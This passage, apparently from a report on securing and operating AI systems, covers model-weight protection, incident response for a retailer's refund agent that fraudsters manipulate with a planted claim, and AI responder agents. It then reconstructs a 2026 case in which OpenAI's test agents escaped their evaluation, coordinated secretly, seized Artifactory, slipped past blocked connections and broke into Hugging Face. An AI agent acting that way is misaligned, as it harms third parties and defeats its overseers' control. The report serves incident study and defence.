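The measures so far assume that the retailer and the developer can trust the cloud provider's machines and staff. Encryption protects the model's weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area of the processor and its memory that the machine's operating system cannot read.

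Before the developer sends anything secret to such a machine, it needs evidence of what is running there. Attestation supplies that evidence in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the cloud provider.
2. When the machine starts, its chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the protected area. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
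3. The developer's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the software the developer approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.

A successful attestation is good evidence that a particular kind of chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of flaws or that the model behaves well. In the disputed blender refund, the retailer's software could have passed attestation and still supplied revision 7 of the returns policy. Attestation also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who could extract or forge the manufacturer's keys could imitate a genuine chip.

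Current hardware has further gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the memory isolation and the check on code depend on a protected area in the machine's main processor as well as on the AI chip. The threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks, so the products offer no assurance against someone who opens the machine and probes it. They also lack a defence against an intruder who combines permitted operations. For example, an intruder could use one approved program to load the weights into memory and another, meant to send results to customers, to send the weights out. The draft mentions two promising remedies, one of which is a research design that removes the main processor from the components users must trust.

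In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate project for February 2026. By April, the company had chosen two other projects. In one, it built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would reveal an intruder who had replaced or altered the model.

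As part of that work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. A retailer would like the same assurance about the model version behind its refund agent, but customers cannot use signatures on internal traffic to check it.

### RAND's five security levels

A developer has to decide how much security is enough. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

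| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encrypted whenever they move |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted interfaces; two independent layers of security |
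| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The levels gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary, but RAND did not offer them as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

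### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

Promises to secure model weights are now common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in 11 developers' policies. It is hard for outsiders to check how well the companies keep these promises, because many details are kept secret to avoid helping attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, such as letting machines run only approved programs. However, Anthropic enforces its limits on outgoing data at the network level, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. This assessment is one writer's reading of public documents, and no outside audit supports it.

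The commentary recommends that companies begin with the models they use internally. Some of these are more capable than any public model, and others have had their safeguards removed for research, so their theft could do more harm than the theft of a public version. The proposal makes sense because internal models have fewer users and less outgoing traffic, so strict limits would disrupt less work.

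Anthropic has published the most specific goals of the companies discussed here, and its record on them is mixed. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built small prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security to match. It aims to complete a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027, but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

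The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. The draft covers measures such as secure buildings and new chips because they take the longest to prepare.

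*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will not pay for this by themselves, because each extra layer costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the public. It therefore favours government help with the cost, through shared funding, guaranteed purchases or shared facilities. This is a standard economic argument and seems right for SL5. It is weaker for the lower levels, where a company protects its own product and its customers' data.

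Stronger isolation can also conflict with monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists versions of Claude that run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret government work. Users need a security clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic did not monitor how they used the models. If a developer cannot monitor an isolated system, the customer has to, and the contract should make that explicit.

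### What a cloud provider can observe

Cloud providers normally don't read their customers' code or conversations. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorted the information providers do have by how easily a customer could falsify it, drawing on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
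| Machines rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| Load on each AI chip and its memory | Some providers collect it | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and conversations | Not normally | Does not apply |

The measurements in the first four rows can reveal a good deal about very large jobs. The paper predicted in 2024 that a leading training run would use tens of thousands of AI chips at a fairly constant load, with little internet traffic. In academic tests, programs that classified computing jobs from such measurements were correct about 95% of the time.

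That accuracy would be too low for automatic reports to a regulator. If a provider screened 10,000 large jobs and ten of them broke a rule, an error rate of 5% would mean wrongly flagging about 500 lawful jobs to find nine or ten unlawful ones. To address this problem, the paper suggests that providers first narrow the search by size, ask customers to declare what they are running, and investigate doubtful cases.

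For the refund agent, these measurements mainly help to spot intruders, for example by showing a new machine or a login from an unusual country.

### How contracts divide the duties

Cloud providers usually accept responsibility for the buildings, the hardware and the basic network. They guard the premises, update firmware, dispose of old disks securely and keep customers isolated from one another. Customers are responsible for what they run on top, including their data, their staff's training and their access rules. Many providers sell or include tools for these tasks, but customers have to switch on and configure them.

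Under such a contract, the customer can lose data even when the provider does everything it promised. If a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the retailer's order database, the provider's locks, firewalls and isolation between customers may all have worked. The retailer chose who had access and whether to require a second login step. *Governing Through the Cloud* judged that good practice by both provider and customer would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not well-resourced experts such as state-backed groups.

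### Should cloud providers have a wider safety role?

The same paper argues that, besides protecting their own infrastructure, providers should help secure advanced AI systems, keep records for use after an incident, verify what their largest customers report to regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already give banks and airlines comparable duties. Banks must identify their customers and look for illicit payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board.

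Providers are well placed for some of this work because few of them operate at the scale needed for leading models, and most of the necessary records already exist. They can also shut down an account without its owner's cooperation. If an operator has lost control of an agent or of its own administrator passwords, this may be the only way to stop the agent.

There are serious objections, several of which the paper raises itself. A provider that looks more closely at its customers' work threatens their privacy and trade secrets. A customer with something to hide could divide a job among several providers or move it to a country with weaker rules. Many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so the provider may have a financial reason to overlook a violation. The paper's American example also relies on a 2023 executive order, which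 President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Providers also lack the information to make fine-grained decisions. They can shut down an account, but according to the paper they could not block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If the refund agent's provider closed the retailer's whole account in response to suspicious traffic, it might stop a thief, but it would also stop every legitimate refund and might shut down the retailer's monitors.

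The case for a wider role is therefore strongest for identifying the largest customers, preserving records and acting in a clear emergency. It is weak for judging how an AI system behaves, because the provider mostly can't see that. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, but it would also let the provider see less of other activity.

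Even without legislation, a retailer can agree with its provider in advance on which machines the provider may disconnect, which records the provider will preserve, and whom to call at night. The two companies also need a way to confirm a caller's identity, because an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password may also be reading her email.

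## From an alert to containment and recovery

A caller who has proved her identity still has to know what to ask the provider to disconnect. Operators can settle much of this in advance by writing a response procedure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current guidance, which replaced a handbook from 2012. Recovery usually took a day or two in 2012, but now often takes weeks or months. The new edition lists the results a response should achieve, which each organisation has to turn into steps. It leaves out detailed instructions because techniques change too quickly.

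The table does this for an invented incident involving the refund agent. At 02:30, fraudsters start sending the agent a sentence claiming that the warehouse has already inspected the goods. The agent often accepts this claim, and the fraudsters obtain 40 wrongful refunds an hour, averaging $50 each.

| Step | Time | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 02:45 | An alert reports near-identical claims. The engineer on call opens five traces and finds the same photograph in all of them |
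| Grade severity | 02:52 | She grades the incident "high", at 2,000 dollars an hour |
| Stop further harm | 03:00 | She holds every refund that resembles the five |
| Preserve evidence | 03:05 | She copies the conversations, versions and settings to separate storage |
| Find the scope | 03:30 | She searches earlier sessions, and the company's other agents, for the sentence and its variants |
| Correct | 14:00 | Developers make the payment software look up the inspection itself |
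| Validate | 16:00 | They try the sentence and its variants many times |
| Restore | Next day | They lift the hold for 1% of sessions, then 10%, then all |

### Where an AI incident differs

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually repeat the input, see the same failure and find the faulty line. A language model may answer the same message differently the next time. A wrong answer may also result from a combination of the model's training, its instructions, a retrieved document and the customer's wording. Microsoft advises responders to continue even if they can only narrow down the causes.

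Even an ordinary programming error can be hard to reproduce in an AI product. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning in spring 2026. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so replaying a user's last message in a fresh session would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for staff to reproduce. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells operators to keep the model's raw output, since they may never get the same output again.

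It may also be unclear who should respond. The NIST guidance covers only cybersecurity incidents, which it defines as unauthorised threats to information or systems, or violations of law or security policy. In the disputed blender refund, the agent used its permissions as intended and followed an outdated returns policy. A security team could reasonably say this was not its problem, and the safety team might have nobody on call at night.

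*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. A response procedure that begins only when someone finds an intruder would have missed nearly all of these incidents. The sample predates today's agents and probably omits attacks that victims kept quiet. Since the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has said that it is centralising its response process. A smaller company can start with the rule that whoever receives an alert is responsible for the incident until another named person accepts responsibility.

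### Confirming the incident and grading it

An alert is a reason to investigate, and often has an innocent explanation. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Microsoft's investigation playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 events an hour in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, though the cause may be a heavy user, an automated process or a test. The engineer at the retailer can confirm the failure without reproducing it, because the same photograph appears in claims from five unrelated customers.

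Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and suggest grading them by factors such as the importance of the system, the data affected and how easily the organisation can recover. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds the subject matter and the people affected, since wrong medical advice is more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question. Disclosing one customer's address can matter more than issuing hundreds of improper refunds if that customer is hiding from a violent former partner.

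| Grade | Example at the refund agent | First containment due | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent gives wrong delivery times | Next working day | The product team |
| Moderate | Wrongful refunds of up to 500 dollars an hour | Within an hour | The engineer on call |
| High | Larger losses, or a group of honest customers refused | Within 15 minutes | The engineer on call, or software if nobody answers |
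| Critical | A disclosed address, or an intruder who can change payment limits | Immediately | Software, or anyone on call |

These grades and limits are invented. The first grade will often be wrong, so the engineer should choose the higher grade when in doubt and revise it as she learns more. Microsoft considers an unnecessary escalation a minor problem compared with a late one.

### Containment choices and their costs

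Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Microsoft considers an operator ready if it can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the root cause. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends reversible actions, such as switching an agent to read-only tools.

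| Action, from mildest to strongest | What it stops | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | All refunds through that tool | Honest customers wait, though the agent still answers questions | The agent has another way to pay |
| Require human approval | Wrongful refunds that staff recognise | Staff time and a queue | Hurried staff approve nearly everything |
| Revoke credentials | Anyone using them, including a thief | Other programs that share them stop working | The thief can obtain new ones |
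| Return to an earlier version | Faults introduced since that version | Later repairs are lost too | The fault is older, or the developer has withdrawn the old model |
| Stop the service | Everything the agent does | About 42,000 sessions an hour go to staff or nowhere | Customers depend on it, or an intruder is active elsewhere |

The order is approximate, because the cost of an action also depends on how many customers it affects. If the agent pays 200,000 refunds a day, removing the refund tool delays about 8,300 an hour. At two dollars for each honest customer delayed, as assumed earlier, this costs about 16,600 dollars an hour to stop a fraud that costs 2,000.

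Suppose instead that one refund in 50 resembles the fraudulent ones. Holding these refunds, 167 an hour, stops the 40 wrongful ones and delays 127 honest customers, at a cost of 254 dollars. If each check took two minutes, six employees could keep up, whereas checking every refund would take about 280 employees. The retailer should therefore remove the whole tool only if it can't describe the bad refunds well enough to separate them, or if there are more than about 330 an hour.

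Restoring an earlier version needs particular care when a system's parts change independently. If the retailer restored its search index to the copy from 1 November, it would bring back revision 7 of the returns policy, which caused the blender dispute. Engineers should record which versions of the model, instructions, tools and documents worked together, and restore them as a set.

### When stopping is dangerous

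*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may need to make a "minimum-risk transition" instead of stopping immediately. The robot would move to whichever state is safest for its current task. For example, it could put down the load before switching off.

Software can have the same problem. If the engineer stops the refund agent after it has cancelled a customer's replacement wheelchair but before it has refunded her money, she has neither the wheelchair nor the money. It would be safer to refuse new sessions, let the software finish or reverse any step it had begun, and give staff a list of the unfinished cases. But if the agent is causing the harm, the engineer may have to stop it at once and repair those cases afterwards.

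Stopping can also warn an intruder that somebody has noticed him. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that responders sometimes watch an attacker to learn more, but they call the delay potentially dangerous because he may gain further access, and they advise consulting lawyers first. Watching makes little sense for the refund fraud because the traces already record the method and each hour costs 2,000 dollars.

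### What delay costs

If harm occurs at a steady rate, the total is

rate × (time to detect + time to contain)

Consider a system that issues 40 wrongful refunds an hour, at 50 dollars each. If the problem takes six hours to detect and 30 minutes to contain, the system issues 40 × 6.5 = 260 wrongful refunds, which cost 13,000 dollars. If detection and containment take 15 minutes each, it issues 40 × 0.5 = 20, which cost 1,000 dollars.

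The rate may rise if the fraudsters post their sentence online. If it doubles every hour, the total after T hours is 40 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2.

| Time to detect | Time to contain | Refunds at a steady rate | Refunds if the rate doubles hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 260 | about 5,200 |
| 6 hours | 15 minutes | 250 | about 4,300 |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 | 39 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 | 24 |

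If fraudulent refunds continue at a steady rate, a retailer that takes six hours to notice them gains little from practising faster containment and should improve detection first. But 40 refunds an hour is 960 a day, about the size of the rise that the cumulative sum chart took five days to detect. To notice the fraud in 15 minutes, the retailer needs a monitor that looks for what the claims have in common, such as repeated wording or photographs.

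### Who may order a stop, and what happens if nobody answers

Nelson and colleagues want the response policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior managers may keep decisions such as closing a critical service for themselves. CoSAI's example makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer responsible for doing it, after consulting the legal team. This arrangement is reasonable for a long shutdown. For a hold that anyone can reverse, consulting lawyers at three in the morning does more harm than good, and the engineer should be able to act alone and inform them afterwards.

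More people can be allowed to stop a system than to restart it. An engineer who pauses refunds by mistake makes some customers wait, but restarting them by mistake lets the fraud resume while everyone thinks it is over. The retailer could let anyone on call pause refunds but let only the incident commander restart them. Managers must also not punish people for sensible false alarms, or employees will hesitate to pause refunds.

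Suppose the engineer sleeps through the 02:45 alert and her colleagues arrive at 08:00. Without an automatic response, the fraudsters obtain another 210 refunds. If the software starts holding matching refunds at 03:00 because nobody has answered, they obtain only ten. OpenAI's internal monitor sent severe cases to reviewers within 30 minutes, and a 30-minute delay here would allow 20 more refunds.

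By 08:00 the automatic hold has saved 10,000 dollars by stopping 200 refunds, but it has also cost about 1,270 dollars by delaying honest customers. A false alarm that lasted as long would cost about 1,670 dollars. Holding refunds by default therefore saves money overall if at least one in six unanswered alerts is real. The two-stage monitor would meet that threshold, since its precision is 30%.

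A default to pause also means that payments can stop before anybody wakes up, understands the alert and takes responsibility for interrupting the business. Somebody must then take responsibility for letting them resume. A malicious customer could try to trigger holds deliberately, so the default should cover only as many refunds as necessary to stop the harm. The pause shouldn't expire by itself, since that would restart the fraud while everyone was still asleep, but the software should call more people the longer the pause lasts.

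### Evidence and scope

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Responders can usually follow both recommendations. A hold on payments leaves the agent's container and logs unchanged, so the engineer can apply it immediately. Resetting the agent's memory or replacing its container could destroy evidence, so she should copy them first unless the harm is severe and she has no other way to stop it.

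She also needs to suspend the 30-day deletion for the affected conversations and record her own actions. If she changes three settings in ten minutes and keeps no notes, nobody will know which one stopped the refunds.

To find the scope, responders have to look beyond the first victim. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running on other targets. Microsoft (2026) suggests asking which agents a company has deployed, how it configured them, what data each may access, and whether they used that access as expected. The retailer may have a second agent that handles exchanges and accepts the same sentence. The search should also cover the time before 02:30, which is only when the earliest case found so far began. The results also determine which customers and authorities the retailer has to notify.

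### Correcting, validating and restoring

Blocking the exact sentence would help for an hour or two, until the fraudsters reworded it. Microsoft considers lists of blocked phrases useful in an emergency but bound to fail as a permanent solution. The retailer cannot retrain the developer's model, but it can take this decision away from the model by having the payment software check the warehouse's records itself. A customer's claim about an inspection would then no longer matter, however she worded it.

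One successful test isn't enough to validate a repair that depends on the model's behaviour, such as a new line in its instructions. Suppose the attack sentence worked in 30% of attempts before the repair. If the repair did nothing, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten failures are fairly good evidence that it helped. If the sentence had worked only 2% of the time, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, even without a repair, so ten failures would be almost no evidence. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was now below 2%, and further attempts for each variant of the sentence.

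Restoring the service in stages provides a further test of whether the fault is repaired. With 1% of sessions back to normal, an unrepaired fault that caused 40 wrongful refunds an hour would cause 0.4 an hour. The retailer would have to wait 7.5 hours to expect three, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 10% of sessions restored, the wait would be 45 minutes. Both figures assume that the fraudsters are still trying and that staff recognise wrongful refunds. The fraudsters may have given up during the hold, so a night without wrongful refunds can't replace the deliberate tests.

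Microsoft calls this waiting time a watch period and recommends setting in advance the conditions for ending it. Nelson and colleagues say that responders should check backups for tampering before using them, and write a report on the incident and the response once recovery ends.

### AI agents as first responders

An AI agent can begin investigating an alarm before the on-call engineer is at her computer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. At 02:33 on a Sunday, an alarm went off for a model whose answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the customer impact, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended action. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do.

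The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. It has an index of 107 written playbooks and opens one when it matches the alarm. Each claim in its diagnosis links to the query behind it, so a person can check it. In another case, the agent traced 96.5% of the errors behind an alarm to two isolated groups of servers, although the problem had seemed to affect a whole model. For ambiguous decisions, the team asks models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence.

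A company that sells the tool chose these examples, and Somarouthu gives no overall rate of wrong diagnoses. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a similar speed for failures in its software build system, with a median of 14 minutes to the first analysis, and acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time. Most of Claude's repairs are code changes that an engineer reviews, though a separate agent can gradually switch new features on or off. At 40 wrongful refunds an hour, waiting 14 minutes for a diagnosis would let through about nine, so the retailer should apply its hold first.

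In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Palcuie explains where such diagnoses go wrong. He keeps Claude running at Anthropic and considers it superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and connected them to about 4,000 accounts created in the same period. Claude identified fraud where Palcuie would have reported a software bug.

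Claude did worse with a recurring fault in the cache, which stores intermediate calculations so the system doesn't have to repeat them. When the cache fails, the servers must process many conversations again, so their workload and the errors rise together. Claude concluded that more users had arrived and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie had to correct it six or seven times. He could add a note about this fault, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations too. He also warned that a new colleague would readily accept Claude's mistaken explanation.

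Models have improved since March, as Palcuie expected, but the retailer can still ask a responder agent what else should be true if its explanation is right. For example, if new users were causing the load, the number of incoming messages should have risen along with the work on the servers. Palcuie suggests reversing a suspect change, where that is easy, and checking whether the errors fall.

Boris Tane, who has started a company in this field, wants agents to repair what they can and call a person only for new problems. Hochstein doubts that an agent will always recognise when to call, and imagines engineers joining late and having to fight the agents for control of the system.

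The retailer can limit this risk by permitting a responder agent to read the logs and apply the prepared hold, but not to lift it, change credentials or install another version. These limits should not depend on the agent's instructions alone, because the logs it reads contain the fraudsters' own messages. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for investigation. If the responder uses the same developer's model as the refund agent, one outage can disable both. Engineers therefore need a switch that freezes every responder agent at once, a record of each change the agents made, and enough regular practice to handle an incident without them.

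## How warnings were handled in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Because the evaluation was internal, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time without disrupting customers, which made stopping them an easier decision than suspending the refund agent.

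The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, the internal store that supplied their software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. A version of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

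The dates for OpenAI's side come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal OpenAI team notices both; OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and leave the evaluation running |
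| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and a second alert follows | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control, and rebuild the store |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | The leaders of incident response are unaware of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access; OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
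| 19 July | A third alert concerns an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and start stopping runs |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible, and blocks all new ExploitGym runs |

The first stops came 22 days after the first alert. The complete block came 23 days after that alert and 55 days after the first observation by staff.

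### The warnings in May and June

On 26 May, agents in training runs used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and created files on Hugging Face's public site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But if OpenAI had treated every unapproved internet connection by an agent as an incident and made a named person responsible for it, that person would have had to find out where the traffic went, and could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the breach.

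The delay also affected the model. OpenAI trained its research model while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later discovered that in one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The training sometimes rewarded them for it. Leaving a warning unanswered during training can therefore make the model more likely to cause another incident.

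The alert on 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which are open. The on-call staff correctly found that agents in ExploitGym were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps signs of hacking looked normal because the test was about hacking. A better rule would have been to check whether the test's designers had approved each system the agents were touching. The designers had not approved this use of Artifactory, so under that rule the evaluation would have paused that day, delaying some measurements. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they used it for another week.

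An earlier warning sign was that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to METR, many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these unsolved ones. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Limiting hopeless attempts would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, but it would also have made the test a worse measure of what the models could do with unlimited effort.

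### The outage and the restart

Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that the agents had installed. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running within hours. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July.

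The repair restored a broken service quickly, but it did not take into account what the on-call staff had learned eight days earlier. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They had the flaw fixed, and agents of the same kind started running again on 7 July.

A simple test of the repair would have been misleading. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI attributes this escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. A staged restart, with an alert for any connection to an unapproved address, would have been more likely to catch it. The first such connection came about three days before the breach at Hugging Face.

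OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, but on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet. The agent then found another way out. If the controls had paged someone whenever they blocked an attempt during a hacking test, OpenAI would have had more than a day's notice.

### Why Hugging Face did not respond sooner

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests.

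Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Two later summaries of its investigation disagree about what caused the delay. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced signals, but that nothing combined them during the attack. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the system combined them correctly but did not raise the alert to critical or page the on-call team.

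Hatagale's account better matches what Hugging Face itself wrote. It also fits the fix the company announced, under which a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Each signal was weak before it was combined with the others. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, who co-wrote a study of the response, describes early probes that individually fell below the threshold for escalation. Several weak signals together can be strong evidence of an attack. Suppose a signal is three times as likely during an attack as on a normal day, and the initial odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000. One signal raises the odds only to 3 to 100,000. Ten independent signals multiply the initial odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, raising them to better than 1 to 2. Real signals are seldom independent, since one faulty program can set off several alarms, so the true odds would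 be lower.

The first command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and within 13 hours the agents had administrative access to several groups of machines. If the triage system had paged someone an hour after that command, responders would have had up to 12 hours to limit the damage. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends, so neither company could rely on a procedure that needed senior staff at their desks.

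### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's full account of what the agents did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the account's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a server that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the public, and used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face recovered some of the logs from this server while stopping the intrusion, then matched the commands in them with records from its own machines. The total therefore counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

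| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These daily figures come from noze. Hugging Face could not have seen most of the activity on the first two days, because it took place on other companies' systems. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total.

At one minute per action, a person would need about 290 hours to read the whole log. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse it instead, and says this took hours rather than the usual days. The analysis also found evidence that a plain search could not, because the attacking agents had encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that an ordinary scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, an intruder could have kept using the rest. Hugging Face also began replacing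 other secrets as a precaution.

Some of the evidence was confusing even after decoding. Lee writes that the logs were full of the agents' monologues, and that pieces of test code looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell the test code from rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, but it did not depend on reconstructing every detail of what had happened correctly.

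### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with AI models hosted by other companies. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the analysts had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, since the text can be identical.

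The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model of their own before an incident, and Lee agrees. Hugging Face does not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

Model providers could instead verify incident responders in advance and give them wider access. That would help smaller companies that cannot run a large model, but attackers would try to steal the verified accounts, and the evidence would still leave the victim's systems. A retailer can test the models it expects to use by giving them the log of an old incident and checking which will analyse it.

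### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and it told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, exchanging technical evidence then could have revealed the link three days earlier. OpenAI might then have stopped the evaluation before the agents attacked its own systems.

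On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and an agent created a new administrator account at 16:48. If OpenAI had paused the evaluation 30 minutes after the alert, it would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets.

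### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

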